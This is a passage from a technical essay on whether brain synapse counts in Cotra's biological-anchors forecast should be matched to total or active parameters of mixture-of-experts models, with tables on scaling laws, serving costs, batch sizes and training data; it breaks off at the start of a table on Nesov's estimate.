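Zhao and colleagues' fitted law suggests why such a rule might work. In a dense model, *N* and *M* are equal, so the two size terms add up to (a + c) divided by the model's size to the power α. If *a* and *c* are equal and the term h × M/N is left out, a mixture-of-experts model matches a dense model whose size is between *M* and *N*, and close to the square root of N × M when α is small. For example, with α at 0.2, a model with 100 billion total and 5 billion active parameters would match a dense model of about 18 billion, while the rule gives 22 billion. If *a*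 were larger than *c*, total parameters would matter more than the rule implies.

Fitted laws allow a more direct check. For each mixture-of-experts model, the table below gives the size of the dense model that would have the same predicted error after training on the same data, with all sizes in billions of parameters. The first two models are from the experiments by Ludziejewski and colleagues. One has 8 experts per layer and was trained on 32 billion tokens, and the other has 32 experts per layer and was trained on 16 billion.

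| | 2.1 total, 0.47 active | 5.0 total, 0.32 active | DeepSeek-V3 (671 total, 37 active) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root rule | 0.99 | 1.27 | 158 |
| Law of Ludziejewski and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.93 | 90 |
| Law of Abnar and colleagues | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1,900 |
| Law of Sarkar and colleagues | 1.13 | 1.24 | 170 |

The rule does well for the two small models. For the first, it is within about 15 per cent of all three laws. For the second, it is within 6 per cent of two laws and about 36 per cent above the third.

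However, the rule leaves out training data, which can matter a good deal. Under the law of Ludziejewski and colleagues, the 8-expert model is equivalent to a dense model of 0.52 billion parameters after 1 billion tokens, 0.77 billion after 8 billion and 0.86 billion after 32 billion. With little training, the extra experts add almost nothing, as the equivalent dense size is barely above the active count of 0.47 billion.

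For DeepSeek-V3, the laws' estimates differ by a factor of about 20. The highest, 1.9 trillion, is almost certainly wrong, because it is nearly three times the model's total parameter count. A dense model with 671 billion parameters, trained on the same data, should do at least as well as DeepSeek-V3, which has the same total but uses 37 billion at a time.

The error comes from the formula's third term, 0.46 × A^0.17. This term gives the same benefit for selecting few experts at any model size, while the terms for total and active parameters shrink as models grow. This causes no obvious trouble in a model with a few billion parameters, but at DeepSeek-V3's size the fixed benefit is larger than the whole gain from using every parameter.

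The other two results are also extrapolations. Ludziejewski and colleagues used no model above 5 billion parameters, and their experts were larger than DeepSeek's, which may make their figure of 90 billion too low. The law that Sarkar and colleagues fitted gives a result close to the square-root rule's, but their models used at most half their parameters, so applying the law to a dense model is an extrapolation. For a model of this size, the square-root rule is a reasonable guess, with an error of perhaps a factor of two or more in either direction.

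All these equivalent sizes are also based on prediction error. The experiments on separate tasks suggest that a model's equivalent dense size would be closer to its total parameter count for recalling facts and closer to its active count for solving mathematics problems in a short answer. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones, so the kind of ability can affect the estimate as much as the choice of scaling law.

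## Should synapses be matched to total parameters, active parameters or both?

Cotra's central model is dense, with 3×10¹⁴ parameters, and uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. Suppose it were instead a mixture-of-experts model with 1/32 of its parameters active, about the same fraction as in Kimi K2. Keeping computation at 10¹⁶ FLOP would still require 3×10¹⁴ active parameters, so the total would rise to about 10¹⁶. If the total stayed at 3×10¹⁴, only about 9×10¹² parameters would be active, and computation would fall to about 3×10¹⁴ FLOP per subjective second.

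| Quantity held fixed | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP per subjective second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dense model | 3×10¹⁴ | 3×10¹⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
| Computation | 10¹⁶ | 3×10¹⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
| Total parameters | 3×10¹⁴ | 9×10¹² | 3×10¹⁴ |
| Equivalent dense size | 1.7×10¹⁵ | 5×10¹³ | 1.8×10¹⁵ |

Every row keeps Cotra's ratio of about 33 FLOP per active parameter per subjective second. The last row applies the square-root rule, so its mixture-of-experts model has roughly the same prediction error as the original dense model.

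The gap between the second and third rows is wider than the uncertainty about the synapse count. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* says the brain probably has about 10¹⁴ synapses, though this number is known much less precisely than the number of neurons. Even so, the usual range covers only a factor of ten.

Cotra's wording suggests holding computation fixed, because she defines the anchor's parameter count as the count expected from scaling up the largest current networks until they run on the chosen amount of computation. The largest open networks are now mixtures of experts, so a literal reading gives 10¹⁶ total parameters, which is 10 to 100 times the number of synapses in the brain. Holding total parameters fixed instead preserves the agreement with the synapse count, but it leaves the model with a third of the computation Cotra attributes to the brain, although she deliberately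 allowed ten times the brain's computation to make up for inferior designs.

She did not need to choose between these results, because computation and parameter count rise together in a dense model. For mixture-of-experts models, choosing requires an argument about what a synapse corresponds to.

### Matching total parameters

*10T vs 100T parameter sparse MoE's* (2025), a short blog post, compares the brain with models' total parameters. It describes the leading models of the time as sparse mixtures of experts with at most about 10 trillion parameters, competing with human brains that have 100 trillion. A forum commenter makes the same comparison in more detail. The commenter starts from about 250 trillion synapses and treats them as the total parameters of a model that uses 1/32 of them, or about 8 trillion, on each token.

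The argument for matching synapses to total parameters is that both counts measure what a system stores. Anatomists count a synapse whether or not it has carried a signal recently, and an idle synapse keeps its strength just as an idle expert keeps its parameters. Which synapses and experts are idle also changes quickly. A mixture-of-experts model can use most of its parameters within a page of text, so the parameters it uses on one token are a poor measure of what it has learned.

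A comparison based on storage should account for how much each connection stores. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, collects several estimates. One study found at least 4.7 bits of information per synapse, and others range from a quarter of a bit to 5 bits. At 4.7 bits each, 3×10¹⁴ synapses hold as much as 1.8×10¹⁴ parameters stored at 8 bits. At a quarter of a bit, they hold as much as 9×10¹² parameters, which is lower by a factor of about 19. Total and active parameters differ by a factor of 32 in the example above.

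The brain's pattern of connections carries information, as synaptic strengths do, because learning and development affect which neurons connect. One estimate that Carlsmith cites allows 120 bits to identify a synapse and the two neurons it joins, and only 8 bits for its state. Much of the 120 bits is an address that a computer simulating the brain would need, rather than something a person has learned. But a language model's regular layout takes very little information to describe, so counting only synaptic strengths could understate the brain's storage compared with the model's.

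The main weakness of matching total parameters is that storage alone doesn't produce ability. A lookup table that listed a good response to every possible question would need an enormous amount of memory and almost no computation. Carlsmith rules out such extreme amounts of memory when he estimates the computation needed to match a brain. Mixture-of-experts models can also substitute memory for computation, though less extremely. A model with 3×10¹⁴ total parameters and an active fraction of one in a million would match the synapse count but use only 300 million parameters on each token, a fifth as many as GPT-2 had in 2019.

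A supporter can reply that nobody would build such a model, and that a forecast should assume an active fraction close to those in current use. That is reasonable, but the active fraction then comes from engineering practice, and the synapse count no longer indicates how much computation the model needs.

### Matching active parameters

Explicit supporters of this position are hard to find. The closest is joshjob42, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, who suggests that a "dense-equivalent" model with 100 trillion parameters, the same as the number of synapses, could rival the best humans if trained properly. Such a model would use about 200 trillion FLOP per token, or 3×10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 15 tokens a second.

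That calculation is for a model that uses every parameter on every token, so it matches synapses to active parameters. A mixture-of-experts model that activates 1/32 of its parameters per token would need 3,200 trillion parameters in total to do as much computation. If "dense-equivalent" instead means equal in ability, a model with about 570 trillion total and 18 trillion active parameters would be enough by the square-root rule.

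Karnofsky's decision to leave mixtures of experts out of his comparison with the brain supports the same conclusion, since it implies that their total parameter counts are misleading.

The argument for matching synapses to active parameters is that reasoning seems to depend on them more than recall does, at least in small models. The parameters that are inactive during a calculation may mostly store facts about other subjects. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on gwern.net, notes that even a weak language model from 2024 had much broader knowledge than any individual. GPT-3 could memorise whole pages after training on them once, which almost nobody can do by reading. If a transformative model needs a scientist's reasoning but not such broad knowledge, its total parameter count overstates its useful size.

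However, the brain's synapses also store facts, such as the names of old classmates and the way to the station, and most of them are idle while a person solves an equation. Matching all synapses to active parameters, the ones a model uses on one token, therefore compares the whole brain with only part of the model.

A consistent comparison would match active parameters to active synapses. At Cotra's rates, between 2.5 and 39 per cent of the 3×10¹⁴ synapses would carry a signal in the quarter of a second it takes to read a token. That is between 7×10¹² and 1.2×10¹⁴ synapses. The model in the table that holds total parameters fixed has 9×10¹² active parameters, which is within this range, so this comparison gives no reason to raise the total to 10¹⁶.

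### Matching both

A forecaster can also treat storage and computation as separate requirements, matching total parameters to the number of synapses and the model's computation to the number of signals that synapses carry each second.

Carlsmith's report supports separating the two, though it doesn't discuss mixtures of experts. His estimates of the brain's FLOP/s assume enough memory and communication to make full use of the computation. He warns that a computer with the right FLOP/s would still have to meet other constraints, including memory and the speed of access to it. For example, when Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store all the synaptic strengths, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

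To estimate the brain's computation, Carlsmith assumes average firing rates of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses each second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each arrival. One FLOP is enough to add the synapse's strength to the voltage of the receiving neuron, and 100 covers more complicated processes. This gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

This calculation counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, which Carlsmith calls the "sparse FLOPs assumption". Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, they would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, at least a thousand times the number of spikes arriving. A dense model resembles these simulations, while a mixture-of-experts model is closer to Carlsmith's method.

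Cotra's anchor therefore combines two different assumptions. She starts from an estimate of the brain's computation that leaves out idle connections, then converts it into parameters using a ratio from networks that use all their connections.

### How often is each parameter used?

One way to test whether a model can meet both requirements is to compare how often it uses each parameter with how often the brain uses each synapse:

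**Uses per parameter per second = active fraction × tokens per second**

At 10 tokens a second, a dense model uses each parameter 10 times a second. A sparse model that activates 3 per cent of its parameters per token uses each one 0.3 times a second on average. This is within Cotra's range for a synapse of 0.1 to 2 times a second, while the dense model's rate is five times the top of that range.

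This apparent evidence that mixtures of experts are more brain-like depends on the choice of 10 tokens a second. The table shows the same calculation for the human speeds Cotra considers and for some faster rates. Its middle column uses the active fraction of Mixtral 8x7B.

| Speed | Tokens per second | Dense | 28% active | 3% active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing, 1 word a second | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
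| Speaking, 2.5 words a second | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Reading, 4 words a second | 5.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 0.16 |
| The example above | 10 | 10 | 2.8 | 0.30 |
| joshjob42's rate | 15 | 15 | 4.2 | 0.45 |
| A fast model | 100 | 100 | 28 | 3.0 |

At typing speed, the dense model fits but the sparsest one doesn't. At reading speed, both mixture-of-experts models fit, even though one uses nine times as large a share of its parameters as the other. joshjob42 describes 15 tokens a second as similar to a college graduate's reading speed, but that is about 11 words a second, almost three times Cotra's figure.

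The average also combines very different rates of use within each model. About 1 per cent of Kimi K2's parameters run on every token, or 10 times a second at 10 tokens a second, while each routed expert runs about 0.2 times a second on average. Neurons also fire at different rates, so this doesn't rule out a comparison, but a model and a brain could have similar averages with very different patterns of use.

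The token rate is hard to settle because human speech and reading may be the wrong guides. A model that reasons before it answers can write thousands of tokens that nobody reads. If 50 of those tokens are equivalent to one second of human thought, a model with 3 per cent of its parameters active would use each parameter 1.5 times in that second on average, near the top of the range for synapses. If five tokens are enough, the average would be 0.15, near the bottom of the range.

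At two FLOP per use, a model with 3×10¹⁴ total parameters reaches Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, when it uses each parameter an average of about 1.7 times a second. A dense model would do this at 1.7 tokens a second, a model with 28 per cent of its parameters active at 6, and a model with 3 per cent active at 56. Together, the two requirements constrain only the product of the active fraction and the token rate, so a forecaster needs other evidence to separate them.

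Cotra's own central model fails the test if each use of a parameter takes two FLOP. It runs 3×10¹⁴ parameters on 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, so it uses each parameter about 17 times a second on average, eight times her upper figure for a synapse. Most of the excess comes from the tenfold increase in FLOP she made to allow for inferior designs. Without that increase, the average would be 1.7 uses a second, whatever fraction of the parameters is active at once.

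Matching both quantities is still the most defensible of these comparisons, because it keeps the total parameter count near the synapse count for storage and estimates computation separately. But the limit on computation is very loose. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s includes both 3×10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶, the two results a forecaster gets by splitting Cotra's anchor, so it can't rule out either.

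### Counting sparse firing twice

Cotra's calculation already accounts for how few neurons fire at once, so reducing the anchor for that reason would count the same fact twice. A forecaster might make this mistake by reasoning that if only 1 per cent of synapses are active, the brain is effectively a hundred times smaller than its synapse count suggests.

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains that the brain's computation is estimated from about 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving about one spike a second. At one FLOP per spike, this gives 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The calculation already accounts for the low firing rate, at which only about 1 per cent of synapses receive a spike in any given hundredth of a second.

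Starting from the active synapses instead gives the same answer. In a hundredth of a second, 1 per cent of 10¹⁵ synapses receive a spike, or 10¹³ events, which is again 10¹⁵ events a second. Multiplying the 10¹³ active synapses by one spike a second wrongly gives 10¹³ FLOP/s.

The same error can occur after converting to parameters. Cotra's figure of 3×10¹⁴ parameters comes from the brain's FLOP/s, which already account for the firing rate, so cutting it to 1 per cent, or 3×10¹², counts the firing rate twice. The result would also depend on an arbitrary choice of time window. In a one-millisecond window, only 0.1 per cent of synapses would be active, so the estimate would fall to 3×10¹¹.

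Some older estimates need a correction for sparse firing. Carlsmith reports that in 1998 Nick Bostrom assumed about 100 signals per synapse per second and arrived at 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith considers that rate too high for an average. Replacing it with one signal a second would lower the estimate a hundredfold and count the low firing rate only once.

A direct comparison between synapses and total parameters involves no firing rate, so reducing the synapse count to account for sparse activation isn't double counting. But the reduction changes the comparison from stored size to working size, so the forecaster also has to replace total parameters with active parameters.

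### Matching neither

All these comparisons assume that a synapse and a parameter are about equally useful. If they aren't, the brain may be evidence that a certain size is enough for human abilities, but not that a model needs to be that large.

Carlsmith makes this point about computation with the example of a bridge. If an existing bridge across a river contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough to span the river, but a better design might need far fewer. The same reasoning applies to parameters. Evolution had to build brains from cells, within an energy budget, and engineers face different limits.

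*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* argues that current models already seem too capable for their size. GPT-3 has about a thousandth as many parameters as the brain has synapses. Many results in neuroscience suggest that each synapse is worth thousands of parameters, in which case GPT-3 would be less than a hundred-thousandth of the brain's size. The essay argues that GPT-3 knows and does too much for that to be plausible. But if the ratio is closer to a thousandth, brains appear to waste much of their capacity. Some people also develop surprisingly well after surgeons remove half of their brain in early childhood.

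Sloan (2026), in *The secret of lightness*, expects that someone will eventually build a capable "programmatic reasoner" with around 30 billion parameters, a ten-thousandth of Cotra's central figure. He acknowledges the objection that the brain has hundreds of trillions of synapses. His estimate is close to the number of parameters that Kimi K2 uses on each token, but those are drawn from a total of a trillion, while Sloan's model would use the same 30 billion every time. His estimate is a prediction about future training methods, and no model supports it yet.

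Paul Christiano gave Carlsmith a good reason not to dismiss the brain's size as waste. He expected the brain to perform at least some tasks with close to the greatest possible efficiency while using most of its resources. To match the brain on those tasks, a system would need to be nearly as large.

The gwern.net essay offers another explanation for the large number of synapses: the brain uses far more parameters than it needs for storage because this lets it generalise well from little data, though it memorises facts less well as a result. If so, a much smaller model might match a person's knowledge but still make mistakes that a person wouldn't. The proposal is speculative, and the essay suggests testing it by training models with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps.

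An artificial network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses could still do less than a brain. In one study in Carlsmith's survey, it took a network with seven layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. If most neurons are that complicated, a synapse could be worth many parameters. But another study predicted more than 90 per cent of a simulated neuron's behaviour by adding up its inputs and applying one nonlinear function, which is close to what an artificial neuron does.

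Estimates of how many parameters one synapse is equivalent to therefore range from about a thirtieth, if a synapse stores a quarter of a bit, to several thousand. A forecaster who finds that whole range plausible would gain more by narrowing it than by choosing between total and active parameters, which changes the answer by a factor of only about 30.

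## How does the choice change the implied cost of running the model?

Three models could be matched to a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, the bottom of Cotra's range. The dense model has 10¹⁴ parameters. The other two are mixtures of experts with an active fraction of 1/32. The total-matched model has 10¹⁴ parameters in total, and the active-matched model has 10¹⁴ active parameters.

The table assumes two FLOP per active parameter, one byte of memory per parameter and one user receiving 10 tokens a second. The last two rows convert the results into numbers of accelerators, the chips that run neural networks. They assume the high-performance chip specified in *The qs Inequality* (Adhinarayanan and Jayasena, 2026), with 180 gigabytes of memory and 4.5×10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 8-bit precision. Nvidia's B200 has almost exactly this much memory.

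| | Dense | Total-matched | Active-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 3.2×10¹⁵ |
| Active parameters | 10¹⁴ | 3.1×10¹² | 10¹⁴ |
| FLOP per token | 2×10¹⁴ | 6.3×10¹² | 2×10¹⁴ |
| FLOP/s | 2×10¹⁵ | 6.3×10¹³ | 2×10¹⁵ |
| Storage | 100 terabytes | 100 terabytes | 3.2 petabytes |
| Chips needed to hold the model | 560 | 560 | 17,800 |
| Chips needed for one user's arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.014 | 0.44 |

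All three models fall within Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The total-matched model runs at about a sixteenth of his central estimate, and the other two run at twice his central estimate.

### Memory for idle experts

Serving one user would take less than half of one chip's computing capacity, but storing the parameters would take hundreds or thousands of chips. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, a forum post, gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound on what human-level AI needs, and lists an RTX 4090 gaming card at 8.3×10¹³. That card could do the total-matched model's arithmetic for one user, but it has 24 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take more than 4,000 cards.

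An operator could try to save money by leaving idle experts on disk. *Cacheable by Design?* (2026) tested this with Qwen3-235B-A22B, compressed to 134 gigabytes. Each token required about 12 gigabytes of experts, so a solid-state drive supplying 2.4 gigabytes a second could support one token every five seconds. The measured speed was 0.44 tokens a second with some data already cached in memory. With 32 requests at once, the combined output fell to 0.087 tokens a second because the computer was mostly swapping data in and out. The same drive would take about 22 minutes to supply the experts for one token of the total-matched model.

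Commercial services therefore keep every expert in the accelerators' own memory. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on serving mixture-of-experts models, gives this memory use as the main reason the models are expensive to run.

### Small and large batches

Operators spread the cost by processing many users' requests together in a batch. The chips read a set of parameters from memory once and apply it to every request that needs it. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, models the cost as a race between reading memory and doing arithmetic, which happen at the same time, so the slower one sets the pace:

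**Chip-seconds per token = the larger of (bytes read ÷ (batch size × memory bandwidth)) and (FLOP per token ÷ FLOP/s)**

The next table applies this to the three models, using a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second per chip. For simplicity, it treats all the parameters in the two mixtures as routed experts and assumes the router chooses evenly among them, so the earlier coverage formula gives the share of experts read.

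| Requests in the batch | Share of experts read | Dense | Total-matched | Active-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 12.5 | 0.39 | 12.5 |
| 32 | 64% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 8.0 |
| 280 | Over 99.9% | 0.045 | 0.045 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.044 | 0.013 | 0.40 |
| 9,000 | 100% | 0.044 | 0.0014 | 0.044 |

With a single request, the total-matched model reads 3.1 terabytes and does only two FLOP per byte. The chips could do about 560 in the time it takes to read a byte, so their arithmetic units are almost entirely idle. The model still costs 32 times less than the dense one, but only if we count just the time when the chips are busy. At 10 tokens a second, each of the 560 chips would spend about 0.7 of every 100 milliseconds reading memory, and the operator would have to pay for all of them the whole time.

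With 280 requests, the total-matched model loses its advantage over the dense model. Nearly every expert now has at least one request, so the hardware reads about 100 terabytes for either model. The dense model applies each parameter to all 280 requests, enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, while each expert in the mixture handles only about nine. *XShare* (2026) reports a similar spread in practice, with 32 tokens activating 62 per cent of the experts and 64 tokens activating 95 per cent.

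The full saving returns at about 9,000 simultaneous requests, when each expert also handles about 280. A popular service can have that many. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*, DeepSeek's service produced 168 billion tokens in 24 hours at 20 to 22 tokens a second per answer. This implies roughly 90,000 answers in progress at any moment, though DeepSeek divided them among many copies of the model. A company running one copy for its own staff might never reach 9,000.

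The active-matched model costs 32 times as much as the total-matched one at every batch size, because it needs 32 times as much storage and computation. The dense model's cost relative to these two depends on batch size. It needs as many chips as the total-matched model to store its parameters, but at large batches it costs as much per token as the active-matched model. A forecaster who replaces a dense model with a mixture of experts therefore has to say how many people will use it at once.

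The brain is efficient with a batch size of one. Adam Marblestone, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, pointed out to Carlsmith that the brain stores long-term memory and computes in the same place. A synapse stores its strength and applies it to each arriving signal, so the brain doesn't have to fetch the strength from elsewhere or spread each fetch across thousands of users. A reply to the forum post on hardware makes the related objection that the brain's 10¹⁴ synaptic signals per second are "highly sparse ops", which graphics processors handle very differently. The total-matched model's FLOP/s may be close to the brain's, but moving data would take far more work on conventional chips.

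### What the parameter counts leave out

The attention results that a model stores for earlier tokens also take up memory, and the chips have to read them again for every new token. Unlike the parameters, this stored context belongs to one request, so a larger batch doesn't reduce the memory or reading it requires per request.

DeepSeek-V3 compresses its stored context to about 512 numbers per token in each layer. At two bytes per number and 61 layers, a text of 131,000 tokens takes about 8 gigabytes. A 180-gigabyte chip could hold 22 such texts if it held nothing else. *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (2026) gives the limit on batch size as the memory that the parameters leave free for stored context. Idle experts take up some of that memory, so they can raise the cost a second time by forcing the operator to use smaller batches.

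Erdil calculates that compression also quadruples the arithmetic in DeepSeek-V3's attention compared with a standard design. By his formula, for each new token, attention needs about 16 million FLOP per token already in the text. At 4,600 tokens, this equals the 74 billion FLOP that the active parameters require. At 131,000 tokens, it is 28 times as much.

Nobody knows how a brain-sized model would handle attention, but adding the same amount of attention computation to both models would shrink the ratio between them. If attention doubled the total-matched model's computation per token, the dense model would do about 16 times as much computation per token as that model, instead of 32 times.

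Sending tokens between chips also adds to the cost. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) notes that this happens at every layer. In DeepSeek-V3, sending 7,168 numbers to eight experts in each of 58 layers and collecting the results moves up to 6.7 million numbers per token. This traffic grows in proportion to the batch, so larger batches reduce the cost per token of memory reads but not of communication.

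Adhinarayanan and Jayasena, of the chip company AMD, argue that these overheads can outweigh the reduction in arithmetic. They modelled DeepSeek-V3 on 64 chips alongside a dense model of about 105 billion parameters, which they assumed would be equally good. With texts of 1,000 tokens, the dense model did ten times as much arithmetic but produced 2.1 times as many tokens a second, because the mixture of experts spent most of its time on communication. With texts of 131,000 tokens, the dense model produced 4.5 times as many tokens a second, which they attribute mainly to memory reads.

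The long-text result is probably too high. At Adhinarayanan and Jayasena's batch sizes, each request's share of the parameter reads is 2.8 gigabytes for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.4 for the dense model. Both models also read each request's stored context, which is about 8 gigabytes by Erdil's formula. The totals are about 10.9 and 8.6 gigabytes, a 27 per cent difference, but Adhinarayanan and Jayasena report a sixfold difference in memory costs. They may have counted sparsity twice in their formulas, by dividing the full set of parameters by the few requests each expert handles.

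The short-text result depends on the network and on how the operator arranges the experts. However, *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) concludes that spreading experts over many chips allows batches large enough to make the experts as efficient as dense layers. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, also reports that spreading experts this way can considerably improve performance per dollar.

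### Serving costs in practice

In Erdil's full model, which includes communication, cost is far from proportional to active parameters. He assumes H100 chips, an older Nvidia design, at $2 an hour each, and a provider that strikes a reasonable balance between speed and cost.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens per second per user | Chips | Batch | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
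| Llama 3 70B (dense) | 70 billion | 107 | 7 | 136 | $0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 116 | 54 | 247 | $1.10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 61 | 8 | 58 | $1.31 |

DeepSeek-V3 uses about half as many parameters per token as Llama 3 70B but costs four times as much to run at a similar speed. It costs slightly less than Llama 3.1 405B and runs nearly twice as fast.

Measured costs can be much lower than this when the operator uses larger batches. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that a system of 96 H100s, eight to a machine, produced 22,300 output tokens a second per machine with 2,000-token prompts. That is about 2,800 per chip, or $0.20 per million tokens at Erdil's price. The developers of vLLM, another serving program, report a similar 2,200 tokens a second per chip on the H200, a version of the H100 with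 more memory. They warn that real requests can spread work across the experts less evenly than in training, leaving some chips idle.

Even in the LMSYS system, the arithmetic for active parameters used only about a tenth of the chips' peak capacity. A test on Nvidia's H20 supports the view that other things limit the speed. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports 5,700 output tokens a second per eight-chip machine for DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3. This is a quarter of the H100 result, even though the H20 has only about a seventh of the H100's peak arithmetic and the prompts were twice as long.

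Scaling up the 96-chip result gives a rough cost for the brain-sized models. The total-matched model has 84 times as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V3 and 149 times as many total parameters. Depending on whether cost scales with active or total parameters, serving one user 10 tokens a second would take 0.3 to 0.5 of an H100, or about $0.60 to $1.10 an hour. The active-matched model would take 10 to 17 H100s per user, or about $19 to $34 an hour.

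These prices require at least a few thousand simultaneous users and a network that works as well across thousands of chips as it did across 96. A single user would have to pay for every chip that holds the model, which would cost about $2,500 an hour for the total-matched model and $80,000 for the active-matched one. The number of users can affect the hourly cost per user more than the choice between total and active parameters.

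### The best design for a real cluster

Hardware also affects which active fraction a developer should choose. When Sarkar and colleagues counted only FLOP, the lowest active fraction they tested gave the lowest error. They then combined their scaling law with a model of how quickly a cluster of B200s could train each design, based on timings from real chips, and searched for the best model that a given number of chips could train in a given number of days.

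Designs with lower active fractions used the chips less efficiently. On 512 B200s, the design with the lowest predicted error for a fixed amount of computation took 1.7 times as long per FLOP as the design with the highest active fraction in the comparison. Dividing the model into smaller experts had a larger effect, increasing the time per FLOP by a factor of up to 2.66. The extra time goes to sending tokens between chips, running many small calculations and waiting for the slowest chips.

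In one example, a cluster of 32 chips was available for five days. With a fixed budget of 3.3×10²¹ FLOP, the best active fraction was 1.5 per cent, but the cluster couldn't complete that much computation in time for any design below 4 per cent. When each design instead trained for the full five days, the best one had a higher active fraction and a predicted error 0.031 lower than that of the 1.5 per cent design.

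For 256 chips and 20 days, the search yielded a model that uses 2 of 96 experts per layer. It has about 330 billion parameters, of which 14.5 billion (4.4 per cent) are active, and trains on 1.42 trillion tokens. Training would use only 12.4 per cent of the chips' peak arithmetic capacity, for a total of 1.23×10²³ FLOP. A design with fewer, larger experts could complete 1.94×10²³ FLOP on the same cluster but would have a higher error. Maximizing the arithmetic the chips perform is therefore no better a goal than minimizing error per FLOP.

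Across clusters of 128 to 1,024 chips and training periods of 10 to 40 days, the best active fraction stayed between about 4 and 9 per cent, with no steady trend as the budget grew. The 1/32 (3.1 per cent) used in this section is slightly below that range.

The researchers tested the approach by training four of the designs on B200s. The search correctly predicted the order of their hardware efficiency but exaggerated the differences. It predicted that a model with 250 billion total and 8.5 billion active parameters would be 60 per cent as efficient as the best of the four, but the measured figure was 84 per cent. If the search generally overstates the penalty for a low active fraction, the optimal active fraction could be lower than 4 per cent.

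Which model had the lower error also depended on whether the researchers compared them by FLOP or by chip time. For the same number of FLOP, a model with 126 billion total parameters and smaller experts had a lower error than the 250-billion model for much of the training. When compared by chip time, the larger model began to do better much earlier, although the two error curves were close.

The 256-chip result is less certain because it extrapolates to about 150 times the computation of the largest run used to fit the scaling law. The speed estimates also assume fairly basic training software, and better software could make small experts run faster. Since the search covers only training, a developer who expects to serve long texts or small batches might choose a different active fraction.

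## How does the choice change the implied training data and training compute?

Training takes about six FLOP per active parameter for every token of text:

**Training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

The forward pass accounts for two of the six FLOP. The other four come from the backward pass, which works back from the model's error to find how each parameter should change. For each active parameter, the backward pass uses about two FLOP to measure its effect on the error and two more to carry the error back to the previous layer. Neither pass uses the experts that the router didn't select.

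*Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) calls the multiplier of six a "widely adopted heuristic". Abnar and colleagues compared the estimate it gives with a fuller count that included attention over 2,048-token texts. The two nearly agreed whatever share of experts the router selected, and the gap shrank as models grew. For DeepSeek-V3, the formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.4×10²⁴.

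The compute per token is therefore fairly uncontroversial. The dispute is about how many tokens a brain-sized model would need, and whether that number depends on its active or total parameters.

### Tokens per parameter

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between a larger model and more text. For dense models, training on about 20 tokens per parameter gave the lowest error. They tested this with Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. According to the survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), Chinchilla outperformed much larger models trained with the same compute on fewer tokens.

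That figure is now mostly outdated. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, notes in *Slowdown After 2028* that Meta measured a best ratio of about 40 for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model trained with 65 times as much computation as Chinchilla. Many developers also deliberately go well past the best ratio because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that the ratio of training data to active parameters had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models used about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

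The table gives some examples from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*.

| Model | Design | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | Dense | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Dense | 39 | 39 |
| Llama 3 70B | Dense | 214 | 214 |
| DBRX | Mixture of experts | 91 | 333 |
| Hunyuan-Large | Mixture of experts | 18 | 135 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Mixture of experts | 22 | 400 |
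| Kimi K2 | Mixture of experts | 16 | 484 |

Three of the four mixture-of-experts models trained on close to 20 tokens per total parameter. For at least two of them, the supply of text is a simpler explanation than the old rule holding for total parameters. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.1 405B all trained on 15 to 16 trillion tokens, although their total parameter counts differ by a factor of 2.5 and their active counts by a factor of more than 12.

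### Nesov's estimate for a brain-sized model

Nesov also applied this kind of reasoning to the brain in the forum estimate mentioned earlier, which treats 250 trillion synapses as the total parameters of a mixture of experts.

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
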